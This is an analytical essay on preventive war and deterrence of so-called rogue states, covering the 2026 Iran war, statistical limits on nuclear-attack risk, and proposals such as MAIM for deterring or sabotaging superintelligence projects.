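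The strikes damaged Iran's nuclear program. Before them, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week and probably built warheads within six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026). Afterwards, neither of the two enrichment plants Iran had been operating appeared to work. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed the program by up to two years. In March 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran had not rebuilt the sites or resumed enrichment.

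The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites left about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Most of it is probably in tunnels at Esfahan, which are too deep for even the largest American conventional bomb, so the Americans hit the entrances. Some centrifuges probably survived too. International inspectors had visited Iranian nuclear sites 493 times in 2024 and had been checking the uranium every week. Iran suspended cooperation with them after the attack, so outsiders now know much less about where the uranium is and what condition it's in.

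### The attack of 28 February 2026

Iran looked weak in early 2026. Israel had crippled Iran's main allies, the Iranian currency was collapsing, and in January Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters. In February Iran held three rounds of indirect talks with the United States. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran offered to stop enriching uranium for several years, accept broad inspections and not build up a new stockpile. After that pause it wanted to enrich up to 20%, on a scale that the United States was unlikely to accept. On 27 February Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said a deal was "within our reach", while Trump said he was "not happy" with the talks.

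The next morning the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials on the first day. Trump said he wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb and destroy Iran's missiles, complained of its support for armed groups, and told Iranians to take over their government when the bombing ended. In April he accused Iran of a "relentless quest for nuclear weapons". He argued that Iran would not hesitate to use them, which implies that its leaders cannot be deterred. He also argued that it would use the protection they gave to extort the world, which assumes that its leaders expect the weapons to deter everyone else.

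Trump also called the Iranian threat "imminent". Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said on 2 March that his inspectors saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons" in Iran. An American official told reporters on the day of the attack that the short-term danger came from conventional missiles.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a different reason. He said that Israel was about to attack, that Iran would respond by striking American forces, and that the United States would lose more people if it waited. If he was right, an Iranian attack may have been imminent, but only as a response to a war that America's ally was about to start. The American strike could be called preemptive, but the joint campaign was still preventive. The United States could also have tried to stop Israel instead.

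Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made the strongest argument for acting at that moment. He said Iran was building missiles and drones as a "conventional shield" for nuclear blackmail. American officials estimated that it was making 100 missiles a month. If Iran had built enough of them, nobody could have attacked its nuclear sites without suffering unacceptable losses, much as North Korea's artillery had protected its nuclear programme in 1994. This is a serious argument, but it is an argument for prevention, since it concerns what Iran might be able to do later.

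### Retaliation and the Strait of Hormuz

Iran responded far more violently than it had in 2025. *A security dilemma made worse* (Kelanic, 2026) counts at least 13 countries that Iran targeted, most heavily the Gulf states that host American bases. Iran hit as many as 20 American installations, and by late July at least 18 American troops had died and more than 600 had been wounded. A missile, apparently an American Tomahawk, killed 175 people, most of them children, at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab.

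Iran also hit at least 22 merchant vessels in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The attacks stopped most traffic. At the worst point, Gulf producers had to cut output by 14.4 million barrels a day, the largest supply shock in the history of the oil market.

A ceasefire began on 7 April, and six days later the United States started to blockade Iranian ports. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that would end the fighting, lift the blockade, reopen the strait and start talks on the nuclear programme. The agreement lasted about three weeks. In early July Iran attacked ships that did not use its approved route along the Iranian coast, the United States bombed Iran, and on 10 July Trump declared the ceasefire over.

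Trump paused the strikes on 1 August to allow time for talks, but limited exchanges resumed in September. That month he turned down an Iranian proposal to reopen the strait (Bull, *Negotiations continue after US rejects Iran's latest proposal to open the Strait*, 2026). On 21 November Iran attacked Bahrain, injuring two people and setting fire to an industrial site. On 1 December Trump said "we don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). Between 4 and 6 December, British maritime authorities recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region and classed five as attacks (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

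Kelanic concludes that the war failed in all four of its aims.

| Aim | Situation later in 2026 |
|---|---|
| End the nuclear programme | Little new damage beyond that of 2025, and no removal of the 60% uranium |
| Destroy Iran's missiles | About 70% of missiles and launchers survived, and Iran was rebuilding its factories faster than expected |
| Stop its support for armed groups | Hezbollah joined the war in March, and the Houthis of Yemen began a blockade of Saudi shipping in July |
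| Bring down the government | Still in power under Khamenei's son Mojtaba |

Kelanic works for Defense Priorities, which advocates a smaller American military role abroad. A supporter of the war would also point out that it killed many of the people who ran Iran's armed forces. But the missile estimate came from American intelligence officials, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate what Iran had left.

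### Leaders who expect to die anyway

A rough comparison of the two wars is consistent with the idea that leaders hold back only while restraint might save them. In 2025 Iran's enemies mainly hit nuclear and military targets and stopped after twelve days, and Iran warned the Americans before firing at their base. In 2026 Iran's enemies killed its supreme leader and openly called for the government's overthrow, and Iran closed a strait it had threatened for decades to close.

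Other differences could also explain the change. The second attack was much larger, and different people were in charge after it began. Iran's leaders may have decided that their mild response in 2025 had invited another attack.

Before the Iraq war, Richard Betts warned in *Suicide from Fear of Death?* (2003), which takes its title from Bismarck's description of preventive war, that an invasion might provoke the WMD attack on the United States that it was supposed to prevent. Saddam had no WMD left, so the invasion did not test this argument. Iran had missiles, drones and a long coast on the strait, and used all three.

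Cole Bucy, a former CIA analyst whose job was to see the world as Iran's leaders do, thinks the attack made them less cautious. *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (Bucy, 2026) argues that the survivors probably regard themselves as "dead men walking" and see "little to gain by playing it safe". In Bucy's view, they have concluded that they will survive only by hurting their enemies enough to deter another attack, even if this brings their own government close to destruction. In terms of the earlier inequality, they now place less value on holding back.

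Bucy describes two changes that need different remedies. If the leaders take more risks because they expect another attempt to kill them, a credible promise of safety could make them more careful. But the strikes also killed Ali Khamenei, whose caution had restrained the military hardliners, and shifted power towards them. A promise would do much less to address that shift. Kelanic cites American intelligence that Mojtaba Khamenei, who was wounded in the strike that killed his father and his wife, is more open to building a bomb than his father was.

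Bucy admits that working out what Iran's leaders think is "more art than science", and "dead men walking" should not be taken literally. Iran accepted a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, and since August it has mostly kept the fighting well below March's level. While the memorandum was in force, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that an earlier agreement could have saved senior officials' lives, and that "you cannot gamble with people's lives". Chatham House's *Iran’s calculus* contrasts this with another Iranian official, Rezaei, who said Iran had kept firing for two days after the Americans stopped, to establish "a new level of deterrence". Both men were weighing consequences. The July fighting seems to have strengthened those who, like Rezaei, doubted that an agreement alone could prevent another war.

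The United States has made its promises hard to believe. It attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026 while talks were under way, and Araghchi said on 6 December that "there is no trust". The American military has reportedly proposed killing more of Iran's senior hardliners to push the rest into accepting American terms. In *Targeting Iran's leaders will create a more dangerous regime*, DePetris (2026) argues against this because the plan could work only if the survivors believed that giving in would save them, and killing officials during negotiations is unlikely to convince them of that.

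### The case for the strikes

Defenders of the strikes can point out that Iran was perhaps six months from a finished weapon before June 2025 and still had no known working enrichment plant in March 2026. But almost all of that setback came from the twelve-day war in 2025, so it does little to justify the much costlier war that followed.

The first strikes may have softened Iran's position. A July article in Small Wars Journal (2025) argued that for Iran's leaders pain "is not deterrence. It is confirmation", citing their refusal to give up enrichment. That refusal was a failure of compellence (pressing a state to change course) rather than deterrence. But by February 2026, after the bombing and with American forces gathering nearby, Iran was offering to stop enrichment for several years. If military pressure produced that offer, the pressure worked, and Washington then attacked before finding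 out how much more Iran would concede.

The Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) suggests that pressure could still work, though slowly. Iran's present leaders came of age in the war with Iraq and will fight before they give in, but delay hurts them. Khomeini also gave in after eight years of that war.

A second argument is that Iran had come intolerably close to a bomb. Kelanic replies that Iran did not intend to build one, because it deliberately set up its centrifuges to stop at 60% enrichment and allowed regular inspections. But uranium at 60% needs very little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and she does not mention the computer modelling and explosives work that Iranian scientists were quietly doing in 2024.

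*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* draws on the political scientist Tristan Volpe to explain why a country that could build a bomb within months has trouble convincing its enemies that it won't. Such a country can easily make a believable threat to build one, which a country that can't yet produce bomb material struggles to do, but its enemies may expect it to build the bomb anyway. Fuhrmann had argued that being able to build a bomb can deter an attack if the state can make the material, has a great deal at stake and has not made it obvious that it wants a weapon. Iran's enemies attacked it twice, even though it arguably met all three conditions.

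The last argument is based on Iran's conduct in the war. Iran shut down a fifth of the world's oil supply and fired at 13 countries even though it had no nuclear weapon. If it had had one, it might have done the same and left the United States afraid to respond. But Iran never stopped the tanker traffic during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, though it attacked tankers, and it stopped it in 2026 only after its enemies had killed its leader and called for the overthrow of its government. Those enemies might not have attacked if Iran had had a bomb.

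Iran's behaviour since July gives hawks better evidence. It fired on ships for using the wrong route while a ceasefire was in force, and it has charged some vessels for safe passage. These actions go beyond self-defence, and they would be much harder to stop if Iran had a nuclear weapon. But Iran learned only after the February attack that it could control the strait this way, and it will keep that knowledge whether or not it builds a bomb.

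## How much the record can prove

Iraq, North Korea and Iran are a sample of only three, and no rogue state has carried out the nuclear attack that hawks fear most. Scholars can get a larger sample by studying lesser aggression by many states, but then the result depends on which states they count as rogues.

### Who counts as a rogue

Caprioli and Trumbore (2005), in *Rhetoric versus Reality*, pointed out that nobody had tested the assumption that rogue states are unusually aggressive. They counted as rogues the states that American policymakers had consistently called rogues since 1980, plus others with the traits that supposedly define one. Adding the second group was sensible because politics had shaped the official list.

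The two political scientists looked at disputes from 1980 to 2001 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. As a group, rogue states were no more likely than other states to get into these disputes, initiate military action or use force first.

Trumbore (2008) made a stronger claim in *Current Projects*, a list of his work: that rogues as Washington defines them "behave no differently" in conflicts from other states. A test on a handful of countries can't establish that. Suppose ordinary states start a dispute in 10% of years and rogues in 15%. Over 22 years, five rogues would start about 16 disputes and five ordinary states 11. A standard statistical test would miss a difference that small more than half the time. An average for the group can also hide one very aggressive member, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

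A year later the same two scholars used a different definition of a rogue state and got a different result. *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001* (Caprioli and Trumbore, 2006) ranked states by ethnic and gender discrimination and by abuses against the person, such as torture. The worst offenders were more likely than other states to get into armed disputes, including violent ones. *Rogue states and territorial disputes* (Mitchell and Trumbore, 2014) used a similar definition and found that rogue status raised the chance of a territorial claim by as much as 500%.

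These later findings give some support to the White House's 2002 list of five rogue-state attributes, which put brutality at home first. They don't show that brutal governments ignore threats, because a government can start many disputes and still choose only victims who can't hit back.

Some definitions of "rogue" include aggression, so they can't be used to test whether rogue states are aggressive. Rotberg (2007), in *Repressive, Aggressive, and Rogue Nation-States*, reserves the word for states that are both highly repressive at home and aggressive abroad. Of the ten repressive states in his book, only North Korea, Belarus and Syria qualify. This classification may still help a government decide which states to watch.

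The political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted dictatorships by who can restrain the ruler. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she found that personalist dictators, whom no group can remove, start more military conflicts than civilian regimes with a powerful ruling elite. Those civilian regimes were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Military juntas were also more warlike, because the officers who could restrain the leader were more willing to use force.

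Her findings are the best statistical support for Pollack's worry about rulers surrounded by frightened advisers. They apply well to Saddam and the Kims, and less well to Iran under Ali Khamenei, who had to manage several powerful factions. But her study, like the others, mostly concerns conflicts far smaller than a nuclear attack.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

A long record without an attack limits how likely an attack can plausibly be. If an attack has the same chance r each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any r that would make such a run less than 5% likely, which leaves a maximum of about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. *Estimating the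 chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies it to proofreading. If a reader finds no typos in 20 pages, up to 15% of pages could still contain one, but after 200 clean pages the limit falls to 1.5%.

North Korea has had nuclear weapons for 20 years without using one in an attack, so the rule of three puts the chance of an attack at no more than about 15% a year. (The rule is meant for more than 30 cases, and the exact figure is 14%.) At 14% a year, the chance of an attack in the next 20 years would be 95%. North Korea's record alone therefore can't rule out that Kim is very dangerous.

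Countries have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 500 years since 1945, and none has used one in war in that time. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the chance that a given nuclear state uses one is therefore 0.6% a year, or about 11% over 20 years.

An upper limit isn't a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend combining the record with whatever else is known, which matters most when the event has never been observed. One simple way is to treat a person's earlier beliefs as imaginary years of observation. Suppose a hawk starts as if he had seen one attack in 10 years, and a sceptic as if she had seen one in 100. Each adds the real years without an attack to the imaginary years to get a total, T. The chance of at least one attack in the next 20 years is then 20 / (T + 20).

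| Comparison group | Quiet years | Upper limit over 20 years | Hawk's estimate | Sceptic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 20 | 95% | 40% | 14% |
| North Korea, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China | 36 | 81% | 30% | 13% |
| All nuclear powers | about 500 | 11% | 4% | 3% |

The hawk and the sceptic start with yearly rates that differ by a factor of ten. They remain far apart if they use only North Korea's record, but almost agree if they use the record of every nuclear power. Most of their dispute is therefore about whether the records of other nuclear leaders, such as Charles de Gaulle, are evidence of how Kim Jong Un will behave.

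The hawk can say that French restraint is poor evidence about Kim. The sceptic can answer that leaving France out assumes a ruler's character matters more than his situation, which is what they disagree about. Mao is the sceptic's most useful comparison, because American officials feared him for similar reasons. But he adds only 12 years of rule with nuclear weapons to the record, which isn't enough to settle the matter.

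The figure of 500 also overstates the evidence, because state-years aren't independent. Kim was in much the same position in 2020 as in 2019, so his restraint in the second year adds less evidence than his restraint in the first. The Soviet Union and the United States were restraining each other, and if the Cuban missile crisis had gone badly, both records would probably have ended in the same week. If the 500 state-years are worth only 100 independent ones, the upper limit rises from 0.6% to 3% a year, or about 45% over 20 years.

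Years may also be the wrong thing to count. If a ruler would use nuclear weapons only to avoid being overthrown, a year in which nobody threatens to overthrow him is almost no evidence of what he would do if someone did. No nuclear-armed ruler has ever faced a foreign army about to remove him, so n is zero and the rule gives no limit. The record is therefore weakest for the situation in which Mearsheimer and Walt, like the CIA, thought Saddam most likely to use his worst weapons.

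### Why crises are a biased sample

Cases where deterrence worked are hard to count because most leave little evidence. A historian has to show both that the ruler wanted to attack and that the threat stopped him, since in some peaceful years nobody wanted a war.

Scholars have tried to avoid this problem by studying crises in which one state threatened another and a third promised to defend the victim. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) recounts that Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 58 such cases and judged that deterrence had worked in 34. Lebow and Stein reviewed the same cases, accepted only 10 and found at most two successes. Their one solid success was an American warning to Turkey in 1964 not to invade Cyprus. Huth and Russett replied that even this didn't count, because Washington had threatened to cut off aid, not to fight.

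Huth and Russett defined successful deterrence in nearly the same way as Lebow and Stein, but the two pairs differed over how much evidence they needed that the attacker meant to attack and the defender meant to fight. Huth and Russett relied on statements and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents and other historical evidence of what leaders intended. Achen and Snidal give an extreme example of how much such choices matter. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan, and the United States sent forces to the area. One study counts the crisis as a success for deterrence, another counts it as a failure, and a third leaves it out.

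Fearon argues that better coding would not solve the problem, because states choose which crises to enter. If a defender is obviously willing to fight, only very determined challengers will start a crisis with it, and they are also the least likely to back down.

Suppose 100 governments would like a neighbour's territory, but only 10 are determined to take it and the other 90 are merely tempted. If the neighbour has a firmly committed protector, the 90 do nothing. The 10 determined governments start crises, and eight of them attack. If the protector's commitment is doubtful, 60 of the tempted governments start crises too. When the protector issues a warning, 50 of those 60 back down. The other 10 attack, as do all 10 determined governments.

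| Protector | Crises | Attacks | Share of crises in which the threat fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly committed | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Doubtful | 70 | 20 | 29% |

The firm commitment prevents more attacks but has a much worse record in crises. Lebow and Stein threw out cases in which the threats weren't very credible, so they may have kept mostly firm commitments, the kind in the top row. The low success rate they found could then be correct for those crises and still be of little help to a government deciding whether to make firm commitments.

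A study that includes every pair of states has a different weakness, because most pairs have no reason to fight. Achen and Snidal give the example of an alliance that appears to cut the chance of war by 10%. If half the pairs in the sample never had hostile intentions, the real effect on the others is 20%. Both problems make deterrence look weaker than it is. This helps those who doubt that rogue leaders are undeterrable, but it doesn't entitle them to count every peaceful year as a success for deterrence.

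### When a preventive war breaks even

Cheney and others argued that a small chance of losing a city could justify a war. The earlier version of this calculation used a separate number for the chance of attack after the war. It is often easier to estimate what share of the danger the war would remove.

Suppose a preventive war would kill 200,000 people, the feared attack would kill a million, and the war would halve the chance of that attack. If the chance was 40%, the war cuts it to 20%. That saves an expected 200,000 lives, equal to the war's death toll. Below 40%, the war kills more people than it can be expected to save. In general, the break-even chance is the war's death toll divided by the attack's death toll, then divided by the share of the risk that the war removes.

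| Deaths in the war | Deaths in the attack | Share of the risk removed | Break-even chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 million | Half | 40% |
| 200,000 | 1 million | All | 20% |
| 200,000 | 5 million | Half | 8% |
| 20,000 | 1 million | Half | 4% |
| 200,000 | 1 million | A tenth | None, since it would have to be 200% |

With the figures in the top row, the hawk who looked only at North Korea's record is at the break-even point, and the sceptic, at 14%, is well below it. But if the war would kill only 20,000 people, the sceptic should support it too, unless she uses the record of all nuclear powers. So the two may disagree more about what a war would do than about Kim.

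A hawk would say 200,000 deaths is too high an estimate for a limited strike, because Israel's raids on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors killed very few people. He would also say a million is too low for a nuclear attack, which could hit several cities and bring retaliation that would kill many more people in the attacker's own country. He would add the harm a ruler could do without using his bomb, by invading or blackmailing his neighbours.

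A sceptic would answer that wars tend to grow. A war as deadly as the one in Iraq would put the break-even chance at 60%, and a war within range of Seoul could be deadlier. She would also doubt that the war would halve the danger, given what Saddam did after the attack on Osirak. If a war raises the chance of a nuclear attack, it isn't worthwhile however many people such an attack would kill.

For a country without nuclear weapons, such as Iraq in 2003 or Iran in 2026, the chance of attack also depends on how likely it is to get them. If it has a 50% chance of getting them, the 40% in the top row requires an 80% chance that it would then use them.

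The sceptic can also object that there are ways to reduce the danger without going to war. Suppose better defences and clearer warnings would remove a quarter of it at little cost. Only the further quarter that the war removes then counts in its favour, which doubles the break-even chance to 80%.

Some hawks would prefer to use the upper limit of 95% for North Korea as a precaution. Winkler and his co-authors warn that using such limits in decisions may backfire. In 1961, after France's first quiet year as a nuclear power, the same method would have set an upper limit of 95% on the chance of a French nuclear attack in the following year. The same caution would also apply to a war to disarm North Korea. Nobody has ever tried to disarm a nuclear state by force, so the record sets no upper limit on the chance that the attempt would start a nuclear war. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have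 been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. If an official multiplied the highest plausible chance that Kim would sell a bomb by the highest plausible chance that the buyer would set it off, the result would be far more pessimistic than either limit alone.

The calculation also treats all deaths alike, which governments rarely do. If American officials gave a foreigner's life a tenth of the weight of an American's, a war that killed 200,000 foreigners to protect an American city would break even at 4% instead of 40%. No evidence about Kim or Saddam could show that this weighting was right.

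## The same argument applied to AI projects

Since 2023, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that governments should be ready to sabotage or bomb an AI project before it harms anyone. They mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. It might give one country power over all the others, or it might escape its makers' control and cause human extinction. Such an attack would be preventive, so it raises the question that divided Americans over Iraq, of whether the threat of force would be enough.

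### "A rogue datacenter"

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in *TIME*. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to produce the most powerful AI models. The ban would bind governments and armed forces as well as companies. If a country outside the agreement was assembling a big cluster of chips, he wanted the members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

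Yudkowsky used "rogue" here to describe any large computing cluster outside the agreement. He made no claim about its owner's sanity, cruelty or appetite for risk, and he did not say that threats would fail. An airstrike promised in advance is itself a threat, and it might deter a government that believed it from building the cluster.

MIRI researchers have since drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000, would have to keep them in a monitored building. If a "rogue actor" worked towards superintelligence anyway, the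 coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues expect trouble from countries that refuse to join and from members that cheat, so they too use "rogue" mainly to mean breaking a rule.

The case for using force to uphold such a ban rests on the size of the possible loss, much like Cheney's case for invading Iraq. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. Suppose an airstrike carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people. Its expected toll would be 50 million deaths, or about 0.6% of humanity. The strike would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points, which looks easy if that chance is really 10%.

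But the strike has to reduce the danger, not just postpone it. If another country reaches the same point two years later and runs the same 10% risk, the strike will have achieved nothing unless someone used those two years to make AI safer. By this reasoning, bombing one data centre makes sense only if the ban holds nearly everywhere else, and both proposals begin with a treaty. The 10% figure is a summary of opinion that can't be checked against past cases, because no one has yet built a superintelligence.

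### Deterring superpowers and disarming pariahs

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The plan divides adversaries as the Bush administration did, into those whom threats would restrain and those whom they might not. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

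Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this position, because data centres are hard to protect. Putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a standard one and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

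"Superintelligence Strategy" lists possible attacks on AI projects in order of escalation: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on cooling and power supplies, missile strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities. It describes the missile strikes as probably unnecessary. Most of this is deterrence by denial, but carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't rely on such threats against rogue actors, which they define as "terrorist groups and small pariah states". They argue that because these actors are "less predictable", other states have to limit their capabilities. They propose tracking AI chips as governments track enriched uranium, and making chips that stop working if smugglers move them. They write that MAIM requires dangerous AI to stay in the hands of "rational actors".

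| Proposal | Expected to respond to threats | May not respond | Remedy for those who may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy, 2002 | Cautious great powers, such as the Soviet Union | Rogue states and terrorists, because they gamble or have nothing to protect | Preventive attack if necessary |
| *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* | No claim | Any country that builds outside the ban | Airstrike |
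| Scher and colleagues | Most states, through sanctions and incentives | Countries that refuse to join or cheat | Disruption of the project |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Superpowers | Terrorists and small pariah states, because they are "less predictable" | No access to AI chips |

As in 2002, the rogue category combines terrorists with governments whose capital cities could be destroyed in retaliation. The claim that those governments are "less predictable" is a weak reason for treating them differently from superpowers. North Korea is the most obvious pariah, and Kim Jong Un has treated South Korea much as American intelligence agencies predicted in 2023. If he built a large data centre, it would be as visible as an American one.

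There are better reasons to keep chips away from pariah states. Doing so is much cheaper than a war, and having fewer AI developers reduces the chances of an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI could make cyberattacks harder to trace, which would tempt a government that expected to escape blame, the same argument Cheney made about the anthrax letters.

In 2002, however, the Bush administration relied on deterrence to restrain great powers and claimed a right to strike rogue states first. Under MAIM, it is great powers that face the threat of sabotage, while rogue states face export controls.

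### What sabotage would have to achieve

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and two colleagues raised the most basic objection to MAIM. A government loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so the threatened punishment is hardly worse than obeying.

The earlier inequality shows how demanding this is. Suppose a government values getting superintelligence first at 100 and would lose 5 in wasted money if saboteurs wrecked its project. Holding back gives it 0 if nobody else builds superintelligence and −50 if a rival does. If its own project fails and a rival gets there first, it loses the same 50 in addition to the wasted money.

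| If the government holds back | Chance needed to deter it with sabotage alone | Chance needed if the attack costs it a further 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence | 95% | 33% |
| A rival builds it | 97% | 42% |

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, doubts that sabotage could come close to such certainty. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have. In war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept building. He concludes that MAIM would have to rely on threats against targets unrelated to AI (the last column of the table), and that such threats carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

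Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would help even against a state determined to build superintelligence "at all costs". That state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it might choose slower, less risky methods. If it also refused inspections, it would reveal its intentions, and others could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would go that far if it expected such a response.

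This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to buy time, but a state that continues its project despite sabotage hasn't been deterred. The "sober next steps" presumably include a larger attack.

### Seeing the danger in time

A threat also needs a line that both sides can recognise. Hendrycks's main example of such a line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do all the research needed to produce the next generation. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that AI development has nothing as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A country can automate a little more of its research each month, so its rival may never find an obvious moment to act.

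Abecassis adds that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that foreign spies have to judge with much less access. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts this with the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, which released radioactive dust, whereas a new AI model leaves no such trace. American and British aircraft collected the dust on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the evidence.

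In 2002 American officials had years of inspection reports on Iraq and were looking for solid objects such as shells and centrifuges, yet they still went to war over stockpiles that no longer existed. The evidence about AI projects is weaker, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a similar mistake in which one government wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work, and considers firing missiles at it.

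Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, and it can't see the violation without the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. The comparison with the grid is weaker than it looks, because anyone who blacks out a country knows the act is extreme, while a company that trains a somewhat better model may think it has done nothing unusual.

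Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, and the draft treaty does something similar. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. But the earlier the line is drawn, the more ordinary the forbidden activity looks and the harder it is to justify bombing. Governments that wanted to strike nuclear programmes early had the same difficulty.

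### Builders with nuclear weapons

Iraq in 1981 and 2003, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 and 2026 had no nuclear weapons when their enemies attacked them. The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney therefore argue that a state threatening to sabotage an AI project can be deterred from doing so. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

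In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) ask whether states would fight a preventive war over AI, and see several reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity".

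Even so, Hendrycks and Khoja do not rule out preventive war. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI systems were plainly improving themselves rapidly. They suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

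Hendrycks and colleagues cite American plans to attack China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s to show how strong the temptation to attack can be. But the United States decided not to attack, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Since China now can, the precedent is at least as much evidence against their expectation as for it.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts numbers on the disagreement. It assumes that the United States leads in AI and splits MAIM into three claims.

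| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| If so, it attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying one analyst's guesses at the probability of each claim gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. The second claim fails if China can be deterred from sabotage, and the third fails if the United States refuses to give in to it, so MAIM can fail even if every leader is sane and responds to threats.

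Washington may also try to make sabotage harder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a national strategy for deterring attacks on American AI a significant gap. It proposes commitments to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals an AI model or attacks a data centre. If such a strategy deterred China, it would weaken the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places and security below the highest level, while people who want an American lead should want hardened data centres and a promise of severe retaliation.

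Preventive attacks would be most practical against a weak state without nuclear weapons. Such a state is also among the least likely to build a superintelligence first, unless a treaty has already stopped the leading AI projects.

### Builders who doubt the danger, and builders who don't

A developer who thinks superintelligence will be safe won't give it up for fear of extinction, but may still fear losing a data centre worth billions of dollars. Such developers may therefore be deterrable even if warnings about AI don't move them. Whether they underestimate the risk of extinction or others overestimate it, sabotage is a separate danger. Persuasion may work too. Scher and colleagues say that the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but expect them to act if they come to understand the risk.

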